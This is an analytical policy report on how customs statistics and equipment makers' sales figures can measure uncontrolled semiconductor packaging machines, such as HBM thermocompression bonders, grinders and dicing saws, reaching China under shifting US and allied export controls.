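# What trade and company sales data show about uncontrolled chip-packaging equipment reaching China

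## Packaging machines, their makers, and the two records of each sale

Semiconductor packaging equipment turns a finished wafer, a silicon disc carrying many copies of a circuit, into separate chips that work inside a computer. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, and allied governments later added their own rules. These restrictions mainly covered the machines that make the circuits. Many packaging machines remained uncontrolled for some or all of the years since, although AI processors depend on packaging more than most chips do. Nobody publishes a count of how many of these uncontrolled machines went to China. The closest substitutes are the trading countries' customs statistics and the accounts of the companies that build the machines.

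The industry divides chipmaking into front-end and back-end work. Front-end work makes the circuits on the wafer, using lithography, etching and deposition tools. Back-end work includes cutting up the wafer, connecting and enclosing the chips, and testing them. Besi, a Dutch maker of packaging machines, uses this division in its *Annual Report 2025*, as does SK hynix, a Korean memory maker that does both kinds of work itself. In other cases, a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC makes the wafers, and a packaging contractor (known in the trade as an OSAT) such as ASE or Amkor packages and tests the chips.

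Chip fabrication (the front end) and packaging are less distinct than they were. Advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely in one package, uses etching and plating tools from the front end, and some of the newest bonding machines must run in a front-end cleanroom.

### One memory stack, one processor

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base chip. SK hynix described stacks of up to 16 memory chips at the Hot Chips conference, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). HBM4 was in production with 12 layers, and a 16-layer version was still being qualified.

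Such a stack needs wires that run vertically through the silicon. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes the tools involved. Etchers cut narrow holes into the wafer, and deposition and plating machines fill them with metal to form through-silicon vias. More deposition and plating forms the microbumps, the tiny contacts that connect one layer to the next. These are packaging steps, but front-end-type machines perform them. An and Zhao (2026), in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, describe the plating, polishing and deposition systems that their employer, the American front-end supplier Applied Materials, sells for this work.

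The next step is thinning the wafer. A temporary bonder fixes it to a supporting carrier, a grinder wears away the back, and another etch exposes the ends of the vias. An and Zhao put today's HBM chips at roughly 1/25th the thickness of conventional DRAM. The chips have to be this thin because an HBM4 stack, with all its layers, must fit within 775 micrometres. A dicing saw cuts the wafer into chips with a blade or a laser.

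The thermocompression (TC) bonder is the machine that comes up most often in arguments about HBM and China. It joins chips with heat and pressure, and it has to place each one to within a few micrometres or less. Errors compound as the stack grows. Patel and colleagues estimate the share of good stacks by multiplying the success rates of the bonds. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of stacks with eight bonds are good, compared with about 89% of stacks with twelve.

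Memory makers finish the joints in different ways. Samsung and Micron put a film between the chips and complete each layer with its own cycle of heat and pressure. SK hynix melts the bumps of a whole batch of stacks at once, then fills the gaps and encloses the chips with liquid epoxy in a single moulding step. It calls this method mass reflow-molded underfill. SK hynix still buys thermocompression (TC) bonders, although Patel and colleagues describe its method as a way around thermocompression. They report that it bought these machines only from Hanmi until late 2024. Hanmi has TC bonder designs for both methods, so the machine is relevant whichever one a Chinese memory maker copies.

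SK hynix tests each finished stack before the next step, because a bad one would ruin an expensive package. For tests on a wafer, a machine called a prober presses the wafer's contacts against a probe card, a plate covered in fine needles. A tester then sends signals through the needles and reads the response.

The AI processor starts on a different wafer, usually at a foundry, and goes through its own wafer test and dicing. A bonder then sets it beside the HBM stacks on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very fine wiring. The interposer is needed because each stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, requires more than a thousand wires to the processor. Patel and colleagues say an ordinary circuit board or package substrate cannot carry that many. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The chips are attached to the interposer while it is still a wafer,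 which is then cut into pieces that are mounted on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. Along the way, a moulding machine encloses the chips and another machine may attach a lid. In package test, the last step, a tester checks the finished part in a socket, and a burn-in stage applies heat and voltage so that weak parts fail at the factory.

Hybrid bonding may replace some of these steps. A hybrid bonder places chips so that their copper contacts join directly, with no solder bumps and no gap to fill. The method is already used for processors, but its expected adoption in HBM has slipped to the next generation several times. Patel and colleagues attribute the latest delay to the standards body's decision to allow taller stacks, and in August 2026 An and Zhao still placed hybrid bonding on future roadmaps. The TC bonder is therefore the most important machine to track for HBM in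 the years since 2022.

### The makers

Disco, of Japan, makes dicing saws and laser saws, which cut wafers, and grinders and polishers, which thin them. It also sells the blades and wheels that these machines wear out. Grinders made up 30% of its shipments by value in the last three months of 2025, dicers 28% and consumables 22%, according to Disco's *FY2025 Third Quarter Financial Results* (2026).

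Hanmi, of South Korea, is the leading maker of TC bonders for HBM. *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025) reports that the company had 71.2% of worldwide sales, or $247.7 million, in the first three quarters of 2025. The figures come from the research firm TechInsights, and Hanmi itself publicised them. At that share, the world market was about $350 million over the nine months, which is very small for a machine on which most of the world's HBM depends. The dollar value of the flows described below can therefore be a poor guide to their importance.

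ASMPT, of Singapore, sells bonders ranging from wire bonders for ordinary packaging to TC bonders. Its share of TC bonder sales for HBM was 5.6% in the same period. Besi earns about 80% of its revenue from die attach (placing and joining chips) and most of the rest from moulding and cutting systems. It is also a leading maker of hybrid bonders, and 18 customers have ordered more than 150 from it since 2021.

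Other important suppliers are SEMES, Hanwha and Yamaha Robotics for TC bonders, Kulicke & Soffa for wire bonders, Advantest and Teradyne for testers, and Applied Materials for the front-end-type tools.

### How large the market is

TechInsights, as quoted in Besi's annual report, estimated 2025 sales of all chipmaking equipment at $136 billion. It put assembly equipment at about $5.1 billion and test equipment at $11.5 billion. Front-end equipment made up the remaining 88%.

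The $5.1 billion figure calls for caution because it is not fully clear which equipment it covers. It includes dicing saws, since Besi's breakdown has a category for "Inspection, Dicing, Other". Grinders have no named category and may be counted under "Other" or left out. The figure excludes service revenue. The etching, plating and polishing tools that make vias and bumps are presumably counted in the front-end total, since the breakdown has no obvious place for them beyond a small plating category.

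Disco's *Consolidated Financial Results of Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) put shipments for the year to March 2026 at 442.8 billion yen. If grinders held their 30% share all year, Disco shipped about $0.9 billion of them (at about 150 yen to the dollar), equal to about a sixth of the whole assembly figure. Not all of these grinders were for packaging, since a tenth of Disco's grinder shipments in late 2025 went to the manufacture of blank wafers. But any estimate that concerns HBM would be seriously incomplete without them.

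SEMI (2026), the equipment makers' trade association, compiles monthly sales figures submitted by its members and those of its Japanese counterpart. Its 2025 total for all equipment, $135.1 billion, almost exactly matches TechInsights' number, but the two differ on assembly and packaging. SEMI's July 2026 forecast has that segment growing 9.6% to $6.7 billion in 2026, which implies about $6.1 billion in 2025, a fifth more than TechInsights' figure. SEMI also reports that assembly equipment sales rose 21% in 2025, while TechInsights reports that they were roughly flat. Their figures for test equipment are within a few percent of each other.

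A third firm, Yole Group, includes wafer thinning, dicing and inspection in its definition and expects the market to exceed $9 billion by 2030 after growing almost 6% a year, according to DQIndia's *Advanced packaging fuels transformation in back-end equipment*. That implies roughly $7 billion in 2025. Differences in definition probably explain much of the spread among the three firms' estimates, though none publishes enough detail to prove it. A share of "the packaging equipment market" therefore means little unless the reader knows which firm's definition it uses. The estimates are also going out of date quickly. Total equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 45% higher than a year earlier, according to SEMI's December 2026 release.

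SEMI put China's spending on chipmaking equipment of every kind at $49.3 billion in 2025, more than a third of the world total. It gives no public figure for packaging equipment alone, and its detailed data go to subscribers. Yole estimates that Chinese suppliers meet less than 14% of the country's demand for back-end equipment. If that is right, foreign companies supply more than 86%, and their sales should appear in trade or company sales data.

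### Two traces of one sale

Sales of packaging machines to China usually appear in both customs data and the maker's financial reports. Suppose a Chinese packaging contractor orders a grinder from Disco. When the machine leaves Japan, the exporter files a customs declaration with a code for the type of goods, a value and a destination. Japanese customs adds the machine to that month's exports under the code, and Chinese customs adds it to imports when it arrives. Disco separately records the sale in its accounts and reports the revenue as part of a regional total in a quarterly report.

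The two records of a sale can carry different dates. Disco counts a machine as sold only when the customer has inspected and accepted it, as Disco (2026) explains in its July notes to investors, whereas customs counts it at the border. In January to March 2025, Disco recorded sales of 120.7 billion yen and shipments of 92.5 billion. In April to June 2026, it recorded sales of 114.3 billion and shipments of 135.9 billion. Over the full year to March 2026, the two differed by little more than 1%. Customs data are therefore better compared with Disco's accounts by year than by quarter, though even the yearly match could be worse for a single country than for the whole company.

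The two records also cover different things. Company revenue includes blades, spare parts and repair work as well as machines. Spares and services made up 15% of Besi's revenue in 2025, and goods trade statistics don't count an engineer's visit. Besi also delivers moulding machines from its own plant in Leshan, in western China. A sale from that plant to a Chinese buyer appears in Besi's accounts but not in import statistics. When a chipmaker moves a machine it already owns into a factory in China, customs records an import but no supplier records a sale.

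Governments collect customs data to levy duties and measure trade, and companies break down sales by region to show investors where revenue comes from. Neither record was designed with export controls in mind. The published totals leave out the buyer's name and the machine's model, so they don't distinguish a grinder that thins HBM wafers from one that thins power chips for cars. Whether a sale needed a licence can depend on the buyer, the model and the date.

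## When a sale counts as uncontrolled, and when it shows a gap

"Uncontrolled" describes a sale better than a machine, because the same TC bonder can need an export licence in one month and not in another, or for one Chinese buyer and not for another. A sale is uncontrolled if, on the date it took place, the tool needed no export licence for that buyer and destination. A control gap is a lawful route by which a buyer can obtain equipment that defeats the stated purpose of the controls. Many uncontrolled sales involve no gap, and a gap can exist even where sales need a licence, if officials grant licences too freely.

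### What decides whether a sale needs a licence

Whether a sale counts as uncontrolled depends first on the type of machine. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, publishes a list that gives each type of item a code. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains how the codes work for chipmaking tools. Codes 3B001 and 3B002 include the advanced machines that need a licence for any destination in China. Codes 3B993 and 3B994 cover machines useful for both older and newer chips, which need a licence only for certain plants and companies. An older code, 3B991, describes some packaging equipment, including certain die bonders and wafer-thinning machines, but ordinary commercial buyers in China can receive these without a licence, so such sales are uncontrolled even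 though the machines are on the list.

A sale can need a licence because of who the buyer is or what its plant makes. Some Chinese companies are on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Since October 2022, American exporters have also needed a licence for almost anything they know to be going to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House and State Department official, gives the threshold for DRAM as a half-pitch (a measure of how closely the circuit's lines sit) of 18 nanometres or less. Because the rule depends on the circuits a plant makes, it is less clear how it applies to a contractor that only packages chips.

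That threshold has been important for CXMT, one of China's largest chipmakers and its main hope in DRAM. CXMT's process fell under the 2022 rule. In October 2023 the Bureau changed how it calculates half-pitch, which put the same process above 18 nanometres and outside the rule, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). The Bureau revised its DRAM definition again in December 2024. CXMT was still not on the Entity List in November 2025, according to McGuire.

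A rule's effective date can mislead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with its new machine entries until 31 December.

The seller's country needs the most explanation because the rules depend on both where a machine ships from and where its maker has its headquarters, which are often different places. The three leading American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, while China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States were about $2 billion, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Sees Record 2025 Chip Tool Imports from Singapore, Malaysia* (2026). The companies' factories in Singapore and Malaysia account for part of the difference.

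Until December 2024, whether a sale was legal could depend on which country the equipment shipped from. In an example from Patel and colleagues, Lam Research, an American toolmaker, could not export an etching chamber to China from its American factories. It could still sell the same chamber from Malaysia to an advanced Chinese chip plant, even one on the Entity List, as long as no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

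In the December 2024 rule, the US claimed authority over foreign machines that contain even one chip made with American technology, which in practice means nearly all of them. It exempted 33 countries from much of this, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Singapore.

Whether a packaging machine needs a US licence can depend on its classification and where it ships from. Suppose the buyer is on the Entity List with a "Footnote 5" mark, which the Bureau gives to companies that support advanced chipmaking. The buyer wants a foreign bonder that fits only the old code 3B991 and has little American content. A Japanese company shipping from Japan needs no US licence. A Korean company shipping from South Korea doesn't need one either, because the Footnote 5 rule covers only 3B993 machines when the sale is from a close partner such as South Korea. A Singaporean company shipping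 from Singapore does need one. If the bonder fits none of the listed descriptions, the Footnote 5 rule doesn't apply to it.

### Five ways a machine reaches a Chinese buyer

A total for sales to China can mix five situations:

- No government requires a licence for the machine, whoever buys it.
- One country restricts the sale and another does not. The United States blocks all American tools from going to advanced Chinese plants, for example, while its allies block only some of theirs, according to McGuire.
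- The machine needs a licence and officials grant it. This sale is lawful but not uncontrolled. McGuire reports that some subsidiaries of SMIC, China's leading foundry, face looser licensing terms than their parent and still receive equipment.
- The rules bar only named buyers, and a company they don't name buys the machine. Patel and colleagues describe an unlisted company, Pengjin, building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips.
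- Someone breaks the law. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others used shell companies to deceive American exporters.

Any of the lawful routes can be a gap in the rules. Deception and smuggling are failures of enforcement, and adding machines to the control list would not necessarily stop them.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a sale to an unnamed buyer is illegal. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One building is on the Entity List, but the other can import tools for older kinds of chip. If a tool stays in the unlisted building and only the wafers move, customs data look the same whether or not the tool works on restricted chips. If the tool itself moves to a different user within China, US rules treat the move as a transfer that can need its own licence.

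### What the rules covered, and when

The table shows the US position. Bonders, grinders and dicers share a column because nothing in the published descriptions of the rules suggests that the United States has treated them differently.

| Date | Bonders, grinders and dicers | Etching and deposition tools for stacking |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No country-wide control. American sellers need a licence for plants that make advanced chips. | Country-wide control on some advanced tools, with no category for through-silicon vias. American sellers need a licence for plants that make advanced chips. |
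| October 2023 | As before, except that CXMT drops out of the advanced-chip rule. | More advanced tools under country-wide control. Still no category for vias. |
| December 2024 | Apparently still no country-wide control. Some foreign sellers need a US licence for certain named buyers. | Country-wide control on advanced tools for vias, binding from 31 December. Older via tools stay open to unrestricted buyers. |
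| 5 December 2026 | Apparently unchanged. The pending MATCH Act would restrict sales to covered plants. | Apparently unchanged. The MATCH Act would write country-wide controls into law and press allies to match them. |

The December 2024 entry for bonders, grinders and dicers calls for some caution. The rule added controls on 24 types of equipment, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). CSIS describes the foreign-made tools that the rule restricts across all of China as lithography, etching and deposition machines, and singles out tools for through-silicon vias as a noteworthy new category. None of these is a bonder, a grinder or a dicing saw. But the rule sorts machines by technical parameters, so a supplier has to check each model against them.

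Later US rules have regulated packaging far more through the chips that packagers handle than through the machines they buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a rule that January to help foundries and packaging contractors comply with the controls on advanced chips. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is mostly about data centres, but it also tightened the presumptions that packagers must overcome before they export advanced logic chips. The rule's summary lists no new controls on equipment.

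The MATCH Act, a bill to align allied controls with American ones, could soon change the last row of the table. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By late November Congress was negotiating to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls, after which the United States would itself restrict their toolmakers. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The bill was not yet law on 5 December.

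The committee's April text of the bill, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026), sets a minimum list of equipment for country-wide control. The list refers to codes 3B001 and 3B002, certain lithography machines under 3B993, and anything that the United States or a supplier ally already restricts across China under a presumption of denial. It names no bonders, grinders or dicers, but officials could add them in a yearly review if they find that no Chinese company makes a comparable machine in high volume.

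For HBM, the bill's rule about buyers may matter more than its list of machines. The rule sets a presumption of denial for sales to covered plants of any item the United States can bring under its export rules, so it would apply to a TC bonder that appears on no list of machines. The sponsors' summary, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, names CXMT among the companies whose plants the bill would cover. A contractor that only packages chips is a harder case, because the April text mainly describes plants that produce advanced chips. The wording may also have changed since then. For instance, the April version gave allies 240 days, not 150.

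### Four sales

If a Chinese packager of car chips buys a wire bonder, the ordinary machine that connects a chip to its package with fine wires, the sale needs no licence unless the packager is itself a restricted company. The sale also shows no gap in the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it designed them to affect advanced chipmaking without significantly disrupting commercial supply chains, and car chips mostly belong to the commerce it meant to leave alone. But McGuire wants to slow China's growth in older chips too, and by that standard even the sale of a wire bonder might show a gap.

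A TC bonder sold to CXMT in 2023 is harder to classify. A Korean supplier would normally not have needed a licence, because South Korea had no controls equivalent to the American ones and the US did not extend its rules to more foreign-made tools until December 2024. Whether an American supplier needed one could depend on when in 2023 it made the sale, because the October 2023 rule moved CXMT's process outside the threshold.

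Whether the CXMT sale shows a gap depends partly on which purpose of the controls it is judged against. The October 2022 controls already aimed to stop China from making its own AI chips. But as CSIS points out, Chinese companies could still buy finished HBM from abroad until December 2024, so a bonder sold in 2023 did not get around any ban on HBM at the time. Bonders last for years, though, and if CXMT used this one to stack HBM in 2025, the sale helped it replace memory it could no longer import. The sale therefore shows a possible gap, depending on how CXMT used the machine after the ban.

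If the same bonder goes to a Korean-owned plant in China, it is just as uncontrolled and adds to the same customs total for Korean exports to China. But it gives no Chinese company a new capability while the plant stays Korean-owned. The April text of the MATCH Act reflects this view, since it exempts existing plants that foreign companies own and operate. That would change if the Korean owner later sold the bonder to a Chinese memory maker. The resale would be lawful if the machine still needed no licence, and neither kind of data would show it, because the machine would cross no border and its original maker would record no new sale.

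An advanced etcher for through-silicon vias that left a factory on 20 December 2024 for an unrestricted Chinese buyer would have been uncontrolled, because the rule was in effect but exporters did not yet have to comply with the new entry. Its maker might not have recorded the revenue until the buyer accepted the machine the following spring, which would make the sale look as if it came after the control. If the machine helped to make HBM, the sale showed a real gap. The government had already decided to close that gap, but doing so would not recover a machine that had already shipped. The MATCH Act addresses the same risk by requiring officials who want to extend its deadline to first report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

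### From sales to a harmful gap

The case that these sales harmed the purpose of the controls can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The tools were uncontrolled when sold.
2. The amount was large.
3. They went to producers of AI memory or AI packages.
4. Controls would have denied those producers the capability.

Therefore there was a harmful gap.

Trade and company figures bear most directly on the premise about the amount sold. The other premises depend on the rule texts, the identity of the buyers, and a judgement about what those buyers would have done without the machines. The premise about AI producers is needed to exclude wire bonders for car chips, and the one about denied capability is needed to exclude machines that a buyer could easily have replaced, perhaps with a Chinese one.

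The conclusion may depend less on the amount sold than on any other premise. The market for TC bonders is so small that a few dozen in the right plant could matter more than a billion dollars of equipment for ordinary packaging.

Most bonders, grinders and dicers sold to China since 2022 were probably uncontrolled. The exceptions are sales by American companies to plants making advanced chips, sales under US rules to buyers on the Entity List, and, from the end of 2024, some sales from places such as Singapore. Etching and deposition tools are a more mixed case. Advanced tools for through-silicon vias were generally uncontrolled for unrestricted buyers until 31 December 2024 and controlled after that, while older ones remained available. Calling a whole year's exports uncontrolled therefore requires knowing something about the models and the buyers.

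Those who treat large lawful sales as a gap start from a strong premise, that a ban on chips achieves little if China can buy the machines to make them. McGuire calls chipmaking tools the United States' most decisive source of leverage over China in technology. Patel and colleagues add that a rule about particular buyers cannot hold once a machine is in the country, because it is easy to set up an unlisted company next door. They estimated that Huawei's network of chip plants, many of them unlisted, would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024. They think regulators should treat all Chinese plants as interchangeable. On that view, large lawful sales matter whoever the buyer is, since any plant might pass its machines or output to another.

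McGuire proposes restricting, throughout China, every tool that can process the 300-millimetre wafers used to make advanced chips. Read literally, this would cover many modern grinders and dicing saws. But McGuire does not discuss packaging machines, and Patel and colleagues draw their examples of shared plants from front-end work. Their reasoning may well apply to packaging, but it is not direct evidence that Chinese packagers behave the same way.

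The opposing view is that the policy intends these sales. According to CSIS, one of the three aims of the controls since 2022 has been to limit the damage to American industry by letting sales of less advanced technology continue. In December 2024 the Bureau restricted the more advanced tools for through-silicon vias and deliberately left those for older chips on sale. A government that restricts only a narrow set of machines should expect large lawful sales of the rest to a country that makes chips for cars, phones and appliances, even if none of those machines is used on AI chips.

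Even Patel and colleagues, who want tighter controls, accept that a restriction by the United States alone can backfire where foreign competitors sell a similar tool, because the American company loses the business and China gets the machine anyway. The leading makers of TC bonders, grinders and dicing saws are Korean and Japanese, so effective controls would need either allied consent or a much wider claim of American authority. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the MATCH Act goes "way too far" in that direction, as Stan reports.

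The defenders are right that volume alone proves little. But a sale that officials chose to permit may still not have served the stated purpose of the controls. CXMT's process became unrestricted in 2023 because a calculation changed, although its ability to make memory stayed the same. Similarly, in December 2024 the United States banned sales of advanced HBM to China because AI chips depend on it, yet apparently left the TC bonder, the machine that stacks HBM, outside the country-wide controls. A policy of sparing ordinary commerce explains the treatment of the wire bonder much better than that of the TC bonder.

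## What customs statistics record and what they miss

The customs declaration behind each trade figure lists a product code, value, quantity, weight and country. For packaging machines, the codes and countries cause most of the difficulty.

### The codes and their wording

The World Customs Organization, or WCO, maintains the list of product codes that most trading countries share. The first six digits of a code mean the same thing everywhere. Countries then add digits of their own, so China divides its figures down to eight digits and South Korea to ten. Chipmaking machines have their own heading, 8486, with five subheadings. Four of them matter here, and their English wording appears in kanzei.or.jp's *HS Code 8486.40* and companion pages on the same Japanese customs site:

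- 8486.10: "Machines and apparatus for the manufacture of boules or wafers" (a boule is the crystal that manufacturers slice into wafers)
- 8486.20: "Machines and apparatus for the manufacture of semiconductor devices or of electronic integrated circuits"
- 8486.40: "Machines and apparatus specified in Note 11 (C) to this Chapter"
- 8486.90: "Parts and accessories"

The remaining subheading, 8486.30, covers machines for flat panel displays.

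Code 8486.40 covers the machines listed in Note 11(C) of the WCO text. These are machines for making or repairing masks (the plates that carry a circuit pattern for lithography), machines for "assembling semiconductor devices or electronic integrated circuits", and machines that lift, handle, load or unload wafers, chips and displays. Only the assembly machines are packaging equipment. A machine that writes masks can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a few could be worth more than a large order of bonders. The handling machines include systems that carry wafers around a chip plant, such as the overhead track between SMIC's two buildings.

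Under the same notes, a machine that fits heading 8486 belongs only there, so a bonder should not appear under general industrial machinery. Most chip testers belong in Chapter 90, with measuring instruments, so a total for heading 8486 leaves out most test equipment, a segment more than twice the size of assembly equipment.

### Where bonders, grinders and dicing saws fall

The division between 8486.20 and 8486.40 only roughly matches the industry's division between front-end and back-end work. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of an automatic dicing saw from Japan* (2026), a decision on a DAD3430 saw, shows one difference. The decision does not name the maker, but Disco uses the prefix DAD for its dicing saws. A customs broker acting for Samsung Medison proposed 8486.40, arguing that dicing is a back-end step.

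The agency disagreed and put the saw in 8486.20. It reasoned that cutting up a wafer completes its fabrication and comes before assembly, which starts with steps such as die bonding. It also relied on the explanatory notes to the shared code list, which classify wafer dicing saws as manufacturing machines, and wire bonders and encapsulation equipment as assembly machines.

An American ruling on one machine does not bind Chinese or Japanese customs, but South Korea's tariff classifies dicing machines similarly. Treayo's *半导体、集成电路或平板显示器制造用机器及装置;零件、附件*, a Chinese-language copy of the Korean lines under heading 8486, has two lines for dicing machines, both under 8486.20.

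The broker's proposal also shows how easily a declarant can pick a different code from the one customs would choose. The choice usually doesn't affect the duty owed. The American ruling lists the saw's general duty rate as free, and the Korean rate is zero on every line under the heading. Exporters and importers may therefore have little reason to worry about the code's last two digits.

Wafer grinders can fall under two customs codes. The American tariff, in USITC's *Section XVI*, lists grinders and polishers that prepare a wafer for fabrication as wafer manufacturing equipment, which suggests code 8486.10. A grinder that thins a finished wafer for stacking more likely belongs with the dicing saw in 8486.20. The Korean tariff lists grinding machines under both codes. The WCO rule classifies a machine with several uses by its principal purpose, which an importer and an exporter may judge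 differently.

Bonders belong in 8486.40, but the national tariffs barely distinguish between kinds. The Korean tariff puts die attach machines, wire bonders and tape automated bonders on a single line. Another line covers machines for "bonding semiconductor die", together with machines that wash wafers. A TC bonder could plausibly go on either. China's tariff, as HTSHub reproduces it, has one line for wire bonders ("lead bonding" devices in the English text), one for plastic encapsulating machines, and one for all other assembly machines. Japan's export code for 8486.40 has no subdivisions.

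| Machine | Shared code | Chinese line | Korean line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire bonder | 8486.40 | Its own, 8486.40.22 | 8486.40.2010, with die attach machines |
| TC bonder | 8486.40 | Probably 8486.40.29, other assembly machines | Probably 8486.40.2010, possibly 8486.40.2080 |
| Hybrid bonder | 8486.40 | Probably 8486.40.29 | Probably 8486.40.2010, possibly 8486.40.2080 |
| Moulding machine | 8486.40 | 8486.40.21 | 8486.40.2031 |
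| Dicing saw | 8486.20 | Probably 8486.20.90, other chipmaking machines | 8486.20.9600 or 8486.20.9320 |
| Grinder for finished wafers | Probably 8486.20 | Probably 8486.20.90 | Probably 8486.20.9310, with polishers |

The customs statistics of the three countries have no separate line for TC bonders or hybrid bonders. China does have one for wire bonders, so analysts can follow those imports closely, although wire bonders matter least for HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook* (2026) reports that China's wire bonder imports, counted in machines, were up 93% on the year through April 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to Chinese contractors adding ordinary packaging capacity. China's imports of chipmaking equipment as a whole fell 13% over the first four months of the year, so the total can be a misleading guide to packaging equipment.

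Unit counts are less useful when a customs line covers more than one kind of machine. Suppose Korean companies ship 100 wire bonders and three TC bonders in the same month, at illustrative prices of $60,000 and $2 million each. The line would show 103 machines worth $12 million, or about $117,000 apiece. TC bonders would make up half the value, but the average price would look like that of rather expensive wire bonders.

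Korea's actual export figures may include fewer wire bonders than that, because the leading makers of those machines are not Korean. Korean exports to China under code 8486.40.2010 are probably the best public indicator of Hanmi's shipments there, though they would still include ordinary die bonders and machines going to Korean-owned plants in China.

### Why customs codes do not match control lists

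Customs codes classify machines by purpose, while export control entries usually describe their technical capabilities, such as the dimensions they can handle. The two sets of categories therefore don't match.

South Korea's customs statistics, for example, have one line for machines that dry-etch patterns on semiconductor materials. That line could include both advanced etchers for through-silicon vias, which came under American country-wide control at the end of 2024, and older etchers that remained uncontrolled for most buyers. If Chinese buyers had switched their orders from the advanced etchers to the older ones, the customs total might hardly have changed.

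Japan's code for 8486.40 shows the same mismatch, since kanzei.or.jp lists more than 70 entries in Japan's export control order that could apply to goods under that one code. The list is for exporters to check their machines against, and most machines will meet few or none of the entries. The monthly total for the code does not separate machines that needed a licence from those that did not.

The total for 8486.40 therefore does not match trade in uncontrolled packaging equipment. It includes mask tools, wafer-handling systems and any sales that needed a licence. It omits the dicing saws, grinders, and etching and plating tools that HBM also depends on, which are mostly in 8486.20. Adding 8486.20 would include those tools, but also lithography machines and other front-end equipment, which are worth far more.

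### What the published totals show

The most useful series for this subject would be China's imports under 8486.40 from 2021 to 2026, by partner, in dollars and number of machines. Chinese customs collects the data, and UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, holds the six-digit version. The widely quoted analyses by the Washington think tank Silverado, Nikkei Asia and TrendForce give only headline figures for chip equipment as a whole. SemiAnalysis charts a class called "Packaging & Photomask", which presumably corresponds to 8486.40, but prints no values and does not split it by partner. This report therefore has no reliable dollar figure for China's imports of packaging machines, and a share of the total for all chip equipment would be a poor substitute.

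Silverado's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025) puts China's total chip equipment imports at $49.2 billion in 2024, up 17% on 2023, which implies about $42 billion in 2023. Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* gives a record $51.1 billion for 2025.

Even these totals vary by source. TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025), which cites Chinese customs data reported by the Chinese outlet ijiwei, puts 2024 imports at $47.1 billion. The two figures for that year differ by $2.1 billion, several times the world's annual sales of TC bonders for HBM. Changing which customs codes are counted could therefore shift the total by more than the value of the trade that matters most.

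Silverado's figure for 2025 is also higher than SEMI's estimate of China's total spending on chipmaking equipment, $49.3 billion. SEMI's number should be larger, since it should include at least some machines from Chinese makers. Differences in coverage probably explain much of the discrepancy. The 2024 edition of *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* states in its method note that some chip equipment falls outside the codes it uses, and the note's remarks on solar manufacturing suggest that the codes also cover machines for solar cells.

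### When two countries record the same trade

Mirror statistics, the exporter's and importer's records of the same trade, offer a check on the totals. The two records should differ somewhat. China's import values normally include freight and insurance to the Chinese border, while an exporter's values normally leave them out. A machine that leaves in December may arrive in January, so the two countries may count it in different years. The exporter and importer may also choose different codes, as the dicing saw shows, so their totals for heading 8486 can match even when their figures for its subheadings differ.

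A larger difference comes from which country each side records. China attributes an import to the country where the machine was made. An exporting country reports everything it sends to China, including machines made elsewhere that it re-exports. Suppose a grinder made in Japan passes through a Hong Kong warehouse on its way to China. China records an import from Japan, while Hong Kong records an export to China. Japan may have recorded an export to Hong Kong, if the declaration listed Hong Kong as the destination.

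A chart in Silverado's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* compares China's import figures with exporting countries' figures for all chip equipment in 2023. The two match at $11.1 billion for Japan and $2.7 billion for South Korea. Freight and insurance should have made the Chinese figures slightly higher, so these charges are either small relative to the price of the machines or offset by something else. The match suggests that most Japanese and Korean machines bound for China are shipped there directly, and that either country's records could be used for a total of this kind.

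Singapore's and China's records of Singapore's exports to China differ, with one showing $9.0 billion and the other $6.9 billion. The larger figure is presumably Singapore's, because some of China's imports probably pass through Singapore and Hong Kong, according to the chart's heading. A machine from an American or Dutch factory that goes through Singapore would be counted in Singapore's exports but not in China's imports from Singapore.

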